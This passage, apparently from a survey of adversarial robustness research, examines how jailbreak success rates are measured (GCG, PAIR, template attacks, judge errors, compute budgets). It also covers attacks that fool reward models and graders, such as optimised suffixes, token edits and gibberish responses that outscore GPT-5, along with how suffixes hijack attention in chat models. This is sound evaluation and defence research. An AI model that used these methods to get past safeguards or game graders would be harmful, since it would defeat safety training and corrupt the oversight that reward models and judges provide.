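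Tan and colleagues conclude that the phrase test greatly overestimates success. Their conclusion is supported by the fact that some outputs contain no refusal phrases but are still harmless. But the accuracy of the lower figure depends on how often GPT-4o agrees with careful human readers.

### Which prompts belong in the count

Suppose a team tests 100 harmful prompts, and the generator complies with 10 of them before any attack. After the attack, 60 outputs start with the target string. A judge labels 25 outputs compliant, and 5 of these 25 answer prompts from the original 10. The ASR then depends on the definition:

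| Definition | ASR |
|---|---|
| Starts with the target string, all prompts | 60/100 = 60% |
| Judged compliant, all prompts | 25/100 = 25% |
| Judged compliant, only prompts refused before the attack | 20/90 = 22% |

The generator complied with 25% of the prompts under attack. The attack turned 22% of the original refusals into compliance, and this rate is closer to what most people mean by a successful attack. Overall compliance rose by only 15 percentage points, from 10 prompts to 25, because the generator also stopped complying with 5 of the original 10.

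With only 90 prompts, the 22% is an imprecise estimate. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Howe and colleagues use for their generators. For an observed rate p and n prompts, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

For 20 successes in 90 attempts, the interval runs from about 15% to 32%. Unlike the simplest textbook interval, it keeps a sensible width when an attack never succeeds, running from 0% to about 4% for 0 successes in 90 attempts. It accounts only for chance in which prompts were drawn, so a different random seed for the search or errors by the judge could move the result outside it.

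Howe and colleagues include only texts that the model had classified correctly, or harmful requests that it had refused, before the attack. Without this filter, they argue, a mistake on an attacked input could come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. But the filter gives each model a different test set. The smallest Qwen2.5 chat model they tested refused 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, and the largest refused 98%. The small model's attack success rate therefore covers little more than half the requests, presumably those it refuses most reliably, so the comparison may overstate its robustness.

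Tamber and colleagues gave every reward model the same prompts. They discarded each prompt on which any of their models already scored a rejected response above the chosen one, and drew 100 from the rest. This makes the models comparable but removes close calls, where an attack would probably succeed most easily.

Random sampling can also mislead a team that tests only the prompts a generator refused without an attack. Suppose the generator complies with each harmful prompt 10% of the time. In an unattacked run on 100 prompts, it would refuse about 90. If the team then reran those 90 with a suffix that had no effect, the generator would comply with about 9, and the team would report an ASR of 10%. Repeating the unattacked run shows how much of the ASR comes from chance.

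### Steps, queries and compute

The attack success rate (ASR) at a fixed budget does not show how much effort the attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that complies on the first attempt and another that complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%.

Tamber and colleagues report the average number of search steps to success alongside the ASR. They record an attack that has not succeeded after 512 steps as 512, so the average depends partly on the limit. If half the attacks succeed after 50 steps and the other half never succeed, the average is 281 with a limit of 512 and 537 with a limit of 1,024. When more than half the attacks succeed, the median does not depend on the limit.

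Steps are also a poor unit for comparing different attacks. One step in Tamber and colleagues' search scores up to 256 candidate texts, while one step of a template attack, which wraps the request in a ready-made framing, produces a single output. Counting queries to the model reduces this difference, and the JailbreakBench results in Robey's dissertation include average queries and tokens alongside each attack success rate. But query counts treat a query to a model with half a billion parameters the same as a query to one with 70 billion, and they leave out the extra computation needed for gradients.

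Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that the hardware performs. Running a model with N parameters forward over L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs, and the backward pass that computes gradients takes about twice as many. They compare three attacks: a template attack, PAIR and GCG. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. The costs of one step are:

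Template attack: 2N_M L_gen + 2N_J L_J

PAIR: the same, plus 2N_A L_A

GCG: (128 + 3) × 2N_M L_opt + 2N_M L_gen + 2N_J L_J

N_M, N_J and N_A are the sizes of the target, the judge and the rewriting model. L_gen is the output length, L_J is the length of the text the judge reads, L_A is the length of the rewriting model's input and output, and L_opt is the length of the prompt with its suffix. GCG tests 128 candidates per step here, and the 3 accounts for computing the gradient.

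For example, a target model with 7 billion parameters might receive a prompt and suffix totaling 100 tokens and generate 250 tokens of output. A judge with 8 billion parameters then reads 2,000 tokens. Each GCG step uses about 219 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs), of which the search takes about 183, the output 3.5 and the judge 32. A template step uses about 36. Allowing each attack ten steps would give GCG six times as much compute as the template attack.

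The risk-compute curve plots success against this cost. For a budget of λ steps and n prompts, it uses two averages:

Risk: R(λ) = (number of prompts on which the attack succeeds within λ steps) / n

Compute: C(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (cost of the steps used on prompt i, up to its first success or to λ)

Each value of λ gives one point, with C(λ) on the horizontal axis and R(λ) on the vertical. For example, an attack that uses 10 TFLOPs per step might be run on four prompts, succeeding on the first three at steps 1, 2 and 4 and never succeeding on the fourth.

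| Budget λ | Risk | Average compute (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 27.5 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise the curve with two numbers. The first is the compute needed to reach a chosen level of risk, τ:

C@τ = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ τ

In the example, C@0.5 is 17.5 TFLOPs. If the attack never reaches the threshold, they set C@τ to infinity. The other number is average efficiency, which they define through the area under the curve:

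AE = (∫ R dC) / C_max

C_max is the average compute at the largest budget. In the example, the area is about 8.4 and AE is about 0.31. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe AE as risk per FLOP, but dividing an area (risk times compute) by compute gives an average risk. Their published values are in risk per TFLOP, which would require dividing by compute a second time and would give 0.011 per TFLOP in the example. AE is still useful for comparing attacks that never reach the threshold. On one model, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50%, so C@0.5 was infinite for both, but PAIR was seven times as efficient as GCG by AE.

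The study's absolute compute figures are uncertain. Given the average lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, a single call to their judge should take about 29 to 35 TFLOPs. Yet they report that the template attack reached 50% risk on their smallest model using an average of 8.2 TFLOPs. The results may leave out some of the judge's compute.

An infinite C@0.5 in this study means only that ten steps were not enough. Ten steps of GCG at 128 candidates each amount to 1,280 tests, compared with the 256,000 that Zou and colleagues allowed. The risk formula also counts prompts on which the model would have failed without an attack, which may contribute to some of the very high success rates on weakly trained models.

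Attack compute is also hard to compare between models of different sizes, because a forward pass takes more compute on a larger model. C@0.5 for GCG would therefore rise with size even if every model failed at the same step. The larger model would be more expensive to attack for anyone paying for compute, but that is not evidence that it resists suffixes better. Howe and colleagues express attack compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain the target. The Pythia models they studied all trained on roughly the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute is roughly proportional to size, and dividing by it largely cancels the effect of size on the compute per step.

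### Weak budgets and repeated attempts

A low attack success rate (ASR) may mean that the model is robust or the search stopped too soon. Tamber and colleagues tested this on a retriever, a scoring model that ranks passages for a search query. They attacked it with simple character and word edits before and after training it to resist such edits.

| Search | ASR before training | ASR after training |
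|---|---|---|
| 8 beams, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 72% | 9% |
| 16 beams, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 99.7% | 78% |

The larger search can score 16 times as many candidates as the smaller one. Training cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by 63 points when measured with the smaller search, which appears to remove most of the weakness, and by 22 points when measured with the larger one. The training did make the attack harder, but a team that had run only the smaller search would have reported that the model was nearly immune.

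In 2024, Kim and colleagues defined an unsafe output as any output that contains the word "purple", which a program can check without a judge. They trained three chat models of about 7 billion parameters to avoid the word, even in answer to questions that call for it. Before this training, GCG needed 100 steps and a suffix of 20 tokens to attack one of the models. Afterwards it needed more than 500 steps and at least 100 tokens, but the suffixes it found still defeated the defence almost every time.

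Kim and colleagues next trained the models on examples with suffixes. The models then avoided the word 100% of the time when tested on new suffixes that GCG had found for their earlier versions. When Kim and colleagues reran the search on the newly trained models, the rate fell to between 0% and 9%. For the model that had originally needed 100 steps, the search now took 2,300 steps and a suffix of 300 tokens. Anyone who had reused the old suffixes or kept the original search limits would have concluded that the defence worked.

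An attacker can also spend a larger budget on repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The average attack success rate (ASR) per attempt does not determine how many prompts an attack will succeed on after repeated attempts. Suppose the average is 5% and the attacker makes 20 attempts on each prompt. If every attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the attack succeeds at least once on about 64% of prompts (1 − 0.95^20). If it always works on 5% of prompts and never on the others, it still succeeds on only 5%. Most real sets of prompts probably lie somewhere in between.

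The 4.0% success rate that Tan and colleagues report for GPT-OSS-20B on AdvBench is an average over ten runs per request. That average implies only that an attacker who kept the best of the ten runs would succeed on between 4% and about 34% of the requests, if the runs on each request are independent. Each run also tried only 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, less than a tenth as many tests as Zou and colleagues used.

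### When the judge is wrong

A judge resembles a reward model: both take a prompt and a response and return a verdict on them. It can make ordinary mistakes, and an attack can steer outputs towards those mistakes. Let S be the true success rate, m the share of real successes that the judge misses, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then:

measured ASR = S(1 − m) + (1 − S)f

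If S is 10%, m is 10% and f is 5%, the measured ASR is 13.5%, and a third of the counted successes are false. If S is only 1%, the measured ASR is nearly 6%, and about 85% of the counted successes are false. False positives therefore matter most for models with the lowest measured ASRs. A judge with a false-positive rate of 4% could in principle produce the entire 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Tan and colleagues found an ASR of about zero without suffixes, which counts against that explanation, though attacked outputs may be harder to judge than plain refusals.

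Repeated attempts also compound the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly approves 1% of failed outputs, and the search stops at the first approval, 20 failed attempts produce a false success about 18% of the time. With 200 attempts, this rises to about 87%. A method that samples hundreds of suffixes and counts any success therefore needs a much more accurate judge than a method that tests a single suffix.

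The only direct way to estimate m and f is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. Robey's dissertation compares six judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses. A sample of 100 is enough to reject a bad judge, but too small to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 4%.

A judge can also be accurate on the outputs its developers had in mind and poor on others. Kim and colleagues applied HarmBench's classifier to a model's answers to SQuAD, a set of harmless reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia. The classifier rejected 64.3% of the answers. It was built for responses to harmful requests, so this figure does not estimate its error rate on HarmBench. But suffixes often produce strange outputs, which may also differ from the text on which a judge was accurate.

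Using the same judge to guide an attack and score it creates a more serious problem. In *Risk Under Pressure*, PAIR uses the judge's verdict to decide whether to rewrite the prompt. Each attack stops at the first approval, and the same verdicts determine the final count of successes. If the judge wrongly approves an output, the attack stops there and counts as a success. Geisler and colleagues' PGD runs avoid this by using separate judges.

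The same overlap can make a defence look perfect. Kim and colleagues took a benchmark that measures toxicity with an automatic scorer, Perspective API, and used the same scorer as a defence, substituting a refusal for every output it flagged. The measured toxicity of five models, which had ranged from 32% to 92%, fell to exactly 0%. It would have done so however badly the scorer performed, because the defence and the test made all the same mistakes. Measuring how much harmful text remained would require an independent judge or human readers.

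Preference flips on a reward model are detected by comparing two scores, so no judge is needed. But the test relies on the benchmark's label for which response is better, and those labels can also be wrong.

### Three ways a result can carry over

Researchers may say that a result "transfers" when a suffix works on a second model, when a defence works against a second attack, or when a pattern appears in a second set of models, and each of these claims requires a different experiment.

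A suffix transfers if it was optimised on one model and also works on another without further search. Ehghaghi and colleagues report an ASR of 15% on Qwen3-8B for suffixes that GCG found on Qwen2.5-0.5B, although their description of the set-up names a different source model, Tulu3-8B-DPO. Because no search was run on Qwen3-8B itself, the 15% indicates what an attacker could achieve without access to its weights, but not how well the model would withstand a direct search.

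Defence transfer means that training against one attack also protects against a different one. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model to resist gradient-guided token swaps, then attacked it with random edits to characters and words. The training lowered the attack success rate from 93% to 74% and raised the average number of steps from 98 to 226. Against swaps proposed by a language model, it lowered the success rate only from 99% to 97%, but raised the average steps from 49 to 76. Whether a defence appears to transfer therefore depends on the second attack and on whether the study measures success rate or number of steps.

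A finding replicates when the same trend or ranking recurs in new attacks on other models. Howe and colleagues ran separate searches on classifiers from two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and found that the ASR rose smoothly in both as the attacker used more compute. This pattern can recur even if no suffix works on both families, and a suffix that did work on both would not show that their ASRs grow with compute in the same way.

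## Reward models under attack

An attacker can get too high a score from a reward model by adding a suffix to a response, changing some of the response's tokens, or writing a new text from scratch. Researchers have tested all three methods, but the success rates are not comparable because replacing a whole response gives an attacker far more freedom than adding to its end.

### Short suffixes against prompted graders

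Early suffix attacks on automatic graders targeted chat models prompted to score a text, not reward models trained on preferences. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a short universal suffix, meaning one that would raise the score of any text. They used SummEval, which has 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, and TopicalChat, which has 60 conversations with six candidate replies each.

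Their search is greedy. It tries every word in a vocabulary as the first word of the suffix, keeps the one that gives the highest average mark, and then does the same for the next word. The mark is an expected value:

mark = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

P(k) is the probability that the grader gives the mark k, and K is the top mark. This formula lets the search detect smaller changes than the printed mark would. For example, if a suffix raises the probability of a 5 from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected mark changes even though the grader may still print a 3.

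Raina and colleagues ran the greedy search on 40 summaries or 24 replies, using only FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters. They then added the suffixes to new texts and tested them on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The suffixes could make all three models give the top score regardless of the text, and five tokens were enough to raise scores substantially. GCG worked less well than the greedy search, possibly because it tests only a shortlist of words, while the greedy search tests every word exactly.

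Graders that compared two texts were much harder to fool than graders that scored one text at a time. Reward models are trained on comparisons but score each response separately in use, so they resemble the more vulnerable graders. Their scores also have no upper limit, so a suffix can push a bad response well above a good one, whereas a text whose suffix earns it 5 out of 5 from a prompted grader can only tie with an excellent text.

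### Optimised tokens on flawed mathematics

*Reward Under Attack* tests three process reward models on flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Two of the models come from Skywork and have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The third is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The study turns their step scores r₁…rₙ into one score R for the solution, but by different rules:

Skywork: R = rₙ

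Qwen: R = min(r₁, …, rₙ)

The Skywork models estimate at each step the probability that the solution will succeed, so the last estimate determines the score. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so the worst step determines its score. A suffix can't change the Qwen score because the model has already scored the bad step before it reaches the suffix. The researchers therefore placed the adversarial tokens after the solution for Skywork, but between the question and the solution for Qwen.

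| Model | Tokens added | Average score, 8 solutions used in the search (2024) | Average score, 8 held-out solutions (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0 | 0.237 | 0.305 |
| | 50 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| | 100 | 0.954 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0 | 0.287 | 0.320 |
| | 50 | 0.352 | 0.389 |
| | 100 | 0.346 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0 | 0.658 | 0.287 |
| | 50 | 0.354 | 0.282 |
| | 100 | 0.437 | 0.245 |

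For the smallest model, the study also plots the score during the search, where it rises from 0.11 to 0.95. The 0.11 is the score with the added tokens before they are optimised. Without any added tokens the solutions score 0.237, so the attack multiplies the score by four. The same 100 tokens, mostly mathematical connectives and formatting, triple the score on the held-out problems, which makes them a universal suffix. Eight solutions is a very small sample, but this increase of 0.62 is too large to be due to the sample.

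The larger Skywork model's score increased less, which *Reward Under Attack* attributes to the model's size. The 7B model may resist suffixes better, or the search, which ran for 1,000 iterations with a single random seed, may have missed suffixes that work. One optimised token left this model's score at 0.222, lower than with no token, and 100 tokens did no better than 50. An effective search should not do worse when it can use more tokens.

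The same doubt applies to Qwen, where the attack produced no gain that could carry over to new problems. The best 100 tokens lowered the score from 0.658 to 0.437 even on the solutions used in the search. According to the study, this is because raising one step's score lowers another's, and a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. Using the minimum also makes the search harder, because the gradient reflects only that step. Neither reason rules out the existence of high-scoring text, and a policy trained against this model soon reached a score of 1.0 with a sentence that contained no mathematics.

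The study also measures how stable a high score is, with a metric it calls basin volume. The researchers perturbed the optimised tokens by varying amounts, plotted the average score as a surface, and computed the volume under that surface. A large volume means that many neighbouring inputs also score well, so an attacker would not need the exact string. For 100 tokens on the smallest Skywork model, the volume was 1.49 around the optimised tokens and 0.69 around random ones.

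That ratio of 2.2 combines height and width. A surface twice as high everywhere has twice the volume without being any wider. Qwen had the largest volume in the study, 1.57 against 0.42 for random tokens, although the attack on it failed. Basin volume therefore shows that the optimised tokens and their neighbours score better than random ones, but not that they beat the original solution.

### Edits inside a response

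The main attacks by Tamber and colleagues change tokens in the response itself instead of adding a suffix. They attacked three rejected responses for each of 100 RewardBench 2 prompts, for a total of 300 attacks per model. HotFlip swaps succeeded in 95.3% of attacks against their undefended 3B reward model. Attacks took an average of 93.8 steps, with failed attacks counted as 512, so an average attack could score about 24,000 edited versions of a response.

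Swaps proposed by a language model succeeded in 99.3% of attacks, though some of these successes may not be purely errors by the reward model. In one published example, the rejected response gives instructions that the text generator should have refused to give. The swaps turned part of it into warnings that the material is dangerous and not allowed. The edited text is still a poor answer, but it deserves a somewhat higher score than the original.

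### Training against the edits

To make the reward model more robust, Tamber and colleagues added a penalty to the usual pairwise loss. For each response y in a training batch, they made an altered copy y′ with a single edit and penalised the model if the copy scored higher:

penalty = w × max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

If the edit raises the score by 0.5, the penalty is 0.25w, where the weight w sets the strength of the training. There is no penalty if the edit lowers the score. Separate versions of the training used simple character and word edits, HotFlip swaps, or inserted sentences.

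PGD training shifts the token embeddings a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, then trains the model on both the original and shifted inputs. Paraphrase training penalises any difference between the scores of a response and a reworded copy. The combined method uses all the training methods except paraphrase training.

The table gives the results at medium strength. Each cell shows the attack success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets. The last column gives the share of randomly selected sentences that raised the chosen response's score.

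| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
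| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Combined training lowers the success rate of HotFlip attacks from 95.3% to 64.7% and nearly triples the average number of steps, from 94 to 272. Much of the increase in steps comes from the extra failures, each counted as 512 steps. Among successful attacks, the average rises from about 73 steps to about 141.

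Training on HotFlip swaps alone does almost as well against HotFlip as the combination does. The gap between 68.3% and 64.7% is 11 attacks out of 300, which could be chance. The combination's clearer advantage is that it also nearly eliminates failures on inserted sentences.

The strength of the training matters at least as much as the mixture of methods. With a larger weight, HotFlip training alone reduced the attack success rate to 42.0% for HotFlip, 30.3% for simple edits and 89.7% for language-model swaps. All three rates are lower than with the medium-strength combination, and accuracy on ordinary responses was practically the same. The medium-strength results therefore do not show that combining methods protects best against edits.

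Every trained model in the table still fails in at least 96% of attacks with language-model swaps. One likely reason is that each training example contains a single edit, while the attack can make hundreds. The penalty discourages score increases close to the original response, but after 50 edits the text no longer resembles any training example.

Distance from the training examples may also explain why protection against token swaps may not extend to inserted sentences. A swap usually damages the text around it, so a reward model can avoid the penalty by giving garbled text a lower score. This doesn't help against an inserted sentence, which is fluent and leaves the rest of the response complete. PGD training has a similar limit because it uses small shifts in embeddings, and a whole new sentence changes the input far more.

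Medium-strength HotFlip training lowered the failure rate on inserted sentences only slightly, from 2.33% to 2.04%. PGD training raised it to about 4% at both the weak and strong settings. On a reranker, a model that orders search results, training on simple edits raised the failure rate from 21.1% to 23.0%, while training on inserted sentences cut it to 0.2%.

Protection can also carry over in one model but not in another. Training the reward model on inserted sentences raised the average number of HotFlip steps from 94 to 142, a larger gain than PGD training gave. On the reranker, the same training made HotFlip attacks slightly easier, lowering the average from 62 steps to 52.

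The low percentages for inserted sentences may understate the risk, because nobody searched for sentences that raise the score. If each random sentence had an independent 2.33% chance of raising the score, an attacker who tried 100 sentences would find at least one that worked about 91% of the time. If the chance per sentence were 0.03%, the attacker would succeed about 3% of the time.

### Every possible one-token response

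One-token responses are few enough to test completely, whereas a search over long texts can miss the highest-scoring one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tests all of them on ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using a prompt that asks for the greatest thing ever, in one word. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Each token was the whole response rather than a suffix added to an existing one.

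Two reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. The highest-scoring words on a 2B model built on Gemma included "love", "wonder" and "hope", while a 3B model built on Llama ranked "freedom" above "love". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crime, and the Llama model gave its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses used for training.

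The reward models' scales differed even more than their rankings. The average score over tokens ranged from −30.4 for one model to 16.6 for another. On a 27B model from Skywork, the standard deviation was about 3.5, so a suffix that raised a score by 3 points would move it by less than one standard deviation. On another model, with a standard deviation below 0.04, the same increase would be more than 75 standard deviations.

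The reward models tended to score common words higher than rare ones, even when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. This pattern held in eight of the ten models after the researchers adjusted for whether a word was positive or negative. Human preferences don't obviously explain it. The researchers suggest that it comes from the language models on which the reward models were built, which assign higher probabilities to common words.

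The study then uses GCG to search for longer responses on the 2B Gemma model. One of the best results put formatting marks around a word already near the top of the list, which raised its score from 4.6 to 9.0. Longer strings, found with a similar prompt that no longer asked for one word, reached 9.7. They read like garbled greeting cards, with warm wishes and emoji. A search that started from a different text reached 9.3 with different wording, so high-scoring strings are not rare or isolated. The lowest-scoring strings, at about −17, consisted largely of code.

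These results don't give an attack success rate, because the prompt has no correct answer and the researchers did not compare the strings with a reference response. Still, a person judging answers about the greatest thing ever would be unlikely to rate one twice as highly because it was in bold.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, did include reference responses. Their attack, TOMPA, writes a whole response and needs only the reward model's score. Each round has four steps:

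1. A language model, the attack policy, writes responses to ordinary prompts.
2. A fixed mapping replaces each token with another, which turns the responses into gibberish.
3. The reward model scores each gibberish response together with its original prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write the text whose gibberish version scored well.

A language model rarely writes gibberish, so reinforcement learning would have few examples to reward. The mapping solves this by turning everything the policy writes into gibberish from the start. One version of the attack shuffles the vocabulary at random. The other keeps each token's number but looks it up in a different model's vocabulary, where it stands for different text.

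The researchers trained the policy on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses per prompt. A response won if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2. The second target was a Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B.

| Response | Llama-based model: average score | Wins | Qwen-based model: average score | Wins |
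|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answer | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, different vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

Random tokens scored low, so the attack did not succeed simply because these reward models give high scores to any unfamiliar text. The mapping alone did not produce high scores either. Before training, the shuffled responses to the Llama-based model averaged −18.15, and about 1% beat GPT-5. The search found particular patterns, including repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages.

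One of the published responses repeats the text of an unused control token, which a developer could easily filter out. But filtering that token would not stop the whole attack, because the shuffled version succeeded with strings of ordinary identifiers and punctuation.

Zhang and colleagues also cut the responses short to see how the score depends on length. With the different-vocabulary version on the Llama-based model, the first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5, while the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. They conclude that the patterns need a long enough response to work. But cutting a response also removes its ending, and standard reward models compute the score at the last position. The final 256 tokens may therefore act much like a suffix. Attaching them to a short response would help separate the two explanations.

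### What benchmark accuracy says about robustness

A reward model can have a very low error rate on a benchmark's ordinary responses and still make extreme errors on text the benchmark does not contain.

The 3B reward models of Tamber and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether accuracy predicts robustness, because they share the same base model and preference data. Across all the training methods and strengths, average accuracy on two benchmarks stayed between 62.7% and 64.3%, while the success rate of HotFlip attacks, which swap tokens, ranged from 42% to 96%. The most accurate model, trained strongly on inserted sentences, was among the easiest to attack this way, failing in 93% of HotFlip attacks.

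The test used only prompts that every model got right before the attack. The undefended model still failed in 95.3% of HotFlip attacks.

Accuracy may still be somewhat informative when comparing very different models. HotFlip attacks on the benchmark leader that Zhang and colleagues targeted succeeded 88% of the time and took 166 steps on average, compared with 95.3% and 94 steps for the undefended 3B model. The leader was harder to attack, but it is also larger and was trained on far more preference data, so its benchmark rank may have nothing to do with the difference.

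High-ranking models can also score text outside the benchmark very differently. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* uses ten models to score more than 7,000 people, things and concepts as the greatest ever. Five models gave "Unconditional love" the highest score. Two others, both in the top 20 of the original RewardBench, gave their highest scores to "Sports bra" and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, respectively.

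Tests with small, harmless changes have the same weakness as accuracy. *Reward Under Attack* reports that rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering a solution changed the average score of the two 7B process reward models by at most 0.04. This stability is weak evidence of robustness, because the models did not respond reliably to changes that should matter. Adding a false assumption to the reasoning lowered the Qwen score by 0.78 but the Skywork score by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered the Qwen score by only 0.07, so that model gives a solution much the same score with or without the question.

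### If no policy writes gibberish

A developer might reply that a reward model only has to score what a policy writes, and that policies write fluent text. This is a reasonable objection to TOMPA in particular. Zhang and colleagues used a mapping to produce the gibberish, and they switched off the penalty that usually keeps a policy close to the model it started from. One common form of the training objective, with that penalty included, is:

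r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

Here p is the policy's probability for the response, p₀ is the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives each token of a 2,048-token gibberish response a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the trained policy gives each a probability close to 1. With β at 0.01, the penalty is about 200 points. The best version of TOMPA beats GPT-5 by 26 points on average, so the penalty would outweigh the reward gained by writing gibberish.

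The penalty would be smaller for repetitive gibberish, because language models predict repetition well. It is also weaker under GRPO, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, which rescales the rewards and averages the penalty over tokens. In GRPO's usual form, the same response would incur a penalty of only about 0.1, while the rescaled rewards typically differ by 1 or more.

The greater obstacle is probably that a fluent policy would have to produce the gibberish by chance before training could reinforce it. Small steps away from fluent text would probably lower the reward at first, since the untrained gibberish scored far below a normal answer.

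The objection does not apply when someone other than the policy supplies the text. Raina and colleagues considered students who want higher exam marks and developers who want better benchmark results. Neither needs the text to be fluent if no person reads it. A system that selects among responses from outside sources has the same problem, and no training penalty applies to those responses.

The errors also occur on more readable text. Language-model swaps produced more readable text than HotFlip swaps, and they succeeded more often and in about half as many steps. The suffix that fooled the smallest Skywork model consisted mainly of connectives and formatting that a policy routinely writes. Even if a policy never writes a string like TOMPA's, it could still drift towards fluent text that the reward model overrates.

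Some indirect evidence suggests that robustness to strange text also matters for fluent text. Tamber and colleagues found that a judge model preferred policies trained against their combined-training reward models to policies trained against the undefended one. But the combined training included fluent inserted sentences as well as garbled edits, so the benefit may not have come from the garbled edits.

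## Text generators under attack

To work on a generator, a suffix has to change how the reply begins and keep the model from returning to a refusal later. Suffixes from the same search vary greatly in how well they do this.

### How unevenly suffixes work

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google. They ran GCG on 300 AdvBench requests, one at a time, and took further suffixes from the intermediate steps. They added every suffix to each of 741 harmful requests from AdvBench and StrongREJECT, which gave nearly 900,000 attacked prompts.

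A classifier developed for StrongREJECT graded each reply from 0 to 1. Grades of 0.65 or more counted as successes, grades of 0.35 or less as failures, and the rest as borderline. A suffix's universality score is its success rate over the whole set:

U(α) = (number of requests on which α succeeds) / 741

Most of the suffixes scored above 2%, so a suffix built for one request typically worked on at least 14 others. The strongest scored between 20% and 60%. The objective doesn't reward this breadth, because each search used a single request. Suffixes from the same run probably share many tokens, so the 1,200 are not independent, but the spread in their scores shows how much a test can depend on which suffix it uses.

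Average universality also differs between models. In a separate comparison of 30 searches per model, it was 35% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% on Gemma2-2B and 2% on Llama 3.1 8B.

### What a suffix does inside the model

All these models are transformers, in which attention moves information between positions. At each layer, attention adds to the hidden state at a position the sum of contributions from the tokens up to that position, each scaled by a weight between 0 and 1. The template markers that open the assistant's turn come between the suffix and the reply, and the hidden state at the last marker determines the reply's first token.

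Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at that last marker. Let Y be the vector that attention adds there in one layer, and Y_T the part of it that comes from a group of tokens T. The group's dominance score is:

D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / (Y · Y)

Suppose Y is (4, 2), with (3, 2) coming from the suffix, (0.5, 0) from the request and (0.5, 0) from the template. The scores are 16/20, 2/20 and 2/20, or 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Scores always add up to 1, and a contribution that points against the total has a negative score. When one group scores far above the others, Ben-Tov and colleagues say it "hijacks" the context.

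One study compared GCG suffixes with other added text, including random words, formatting instructions and hand-written demands to comply, on 30 harmful requests. Over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as any of the alternatives. In successful attacks, the request contributed very little to the state that determines the model's first word. That state therefore contains little information about what the user asked for, which may explain why the model does not refuse. The model can still answer the request, presumably because the tokens it writes afterwards can attend to the request directly.

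More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance at layer 20 was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). On Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.62 at the best layer. The pattern held among attacks that the model refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of compliance. But at a correlation of 0.55, universality accounts for only about 30% of the variation in dominance ranks, so other properties of a suffix may also matter.

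### Testing the attention explanation

A correlation cannot show that dominance causes the jailbreak, so Ben-Tov and colleagues also intervened in the models.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Block attention from the suffix to the template markers | Nearly all of 1,000 successful attacks fail |
| Block it when the reply already opens with agreement | For most suffixes, over 60% of attacks fail |
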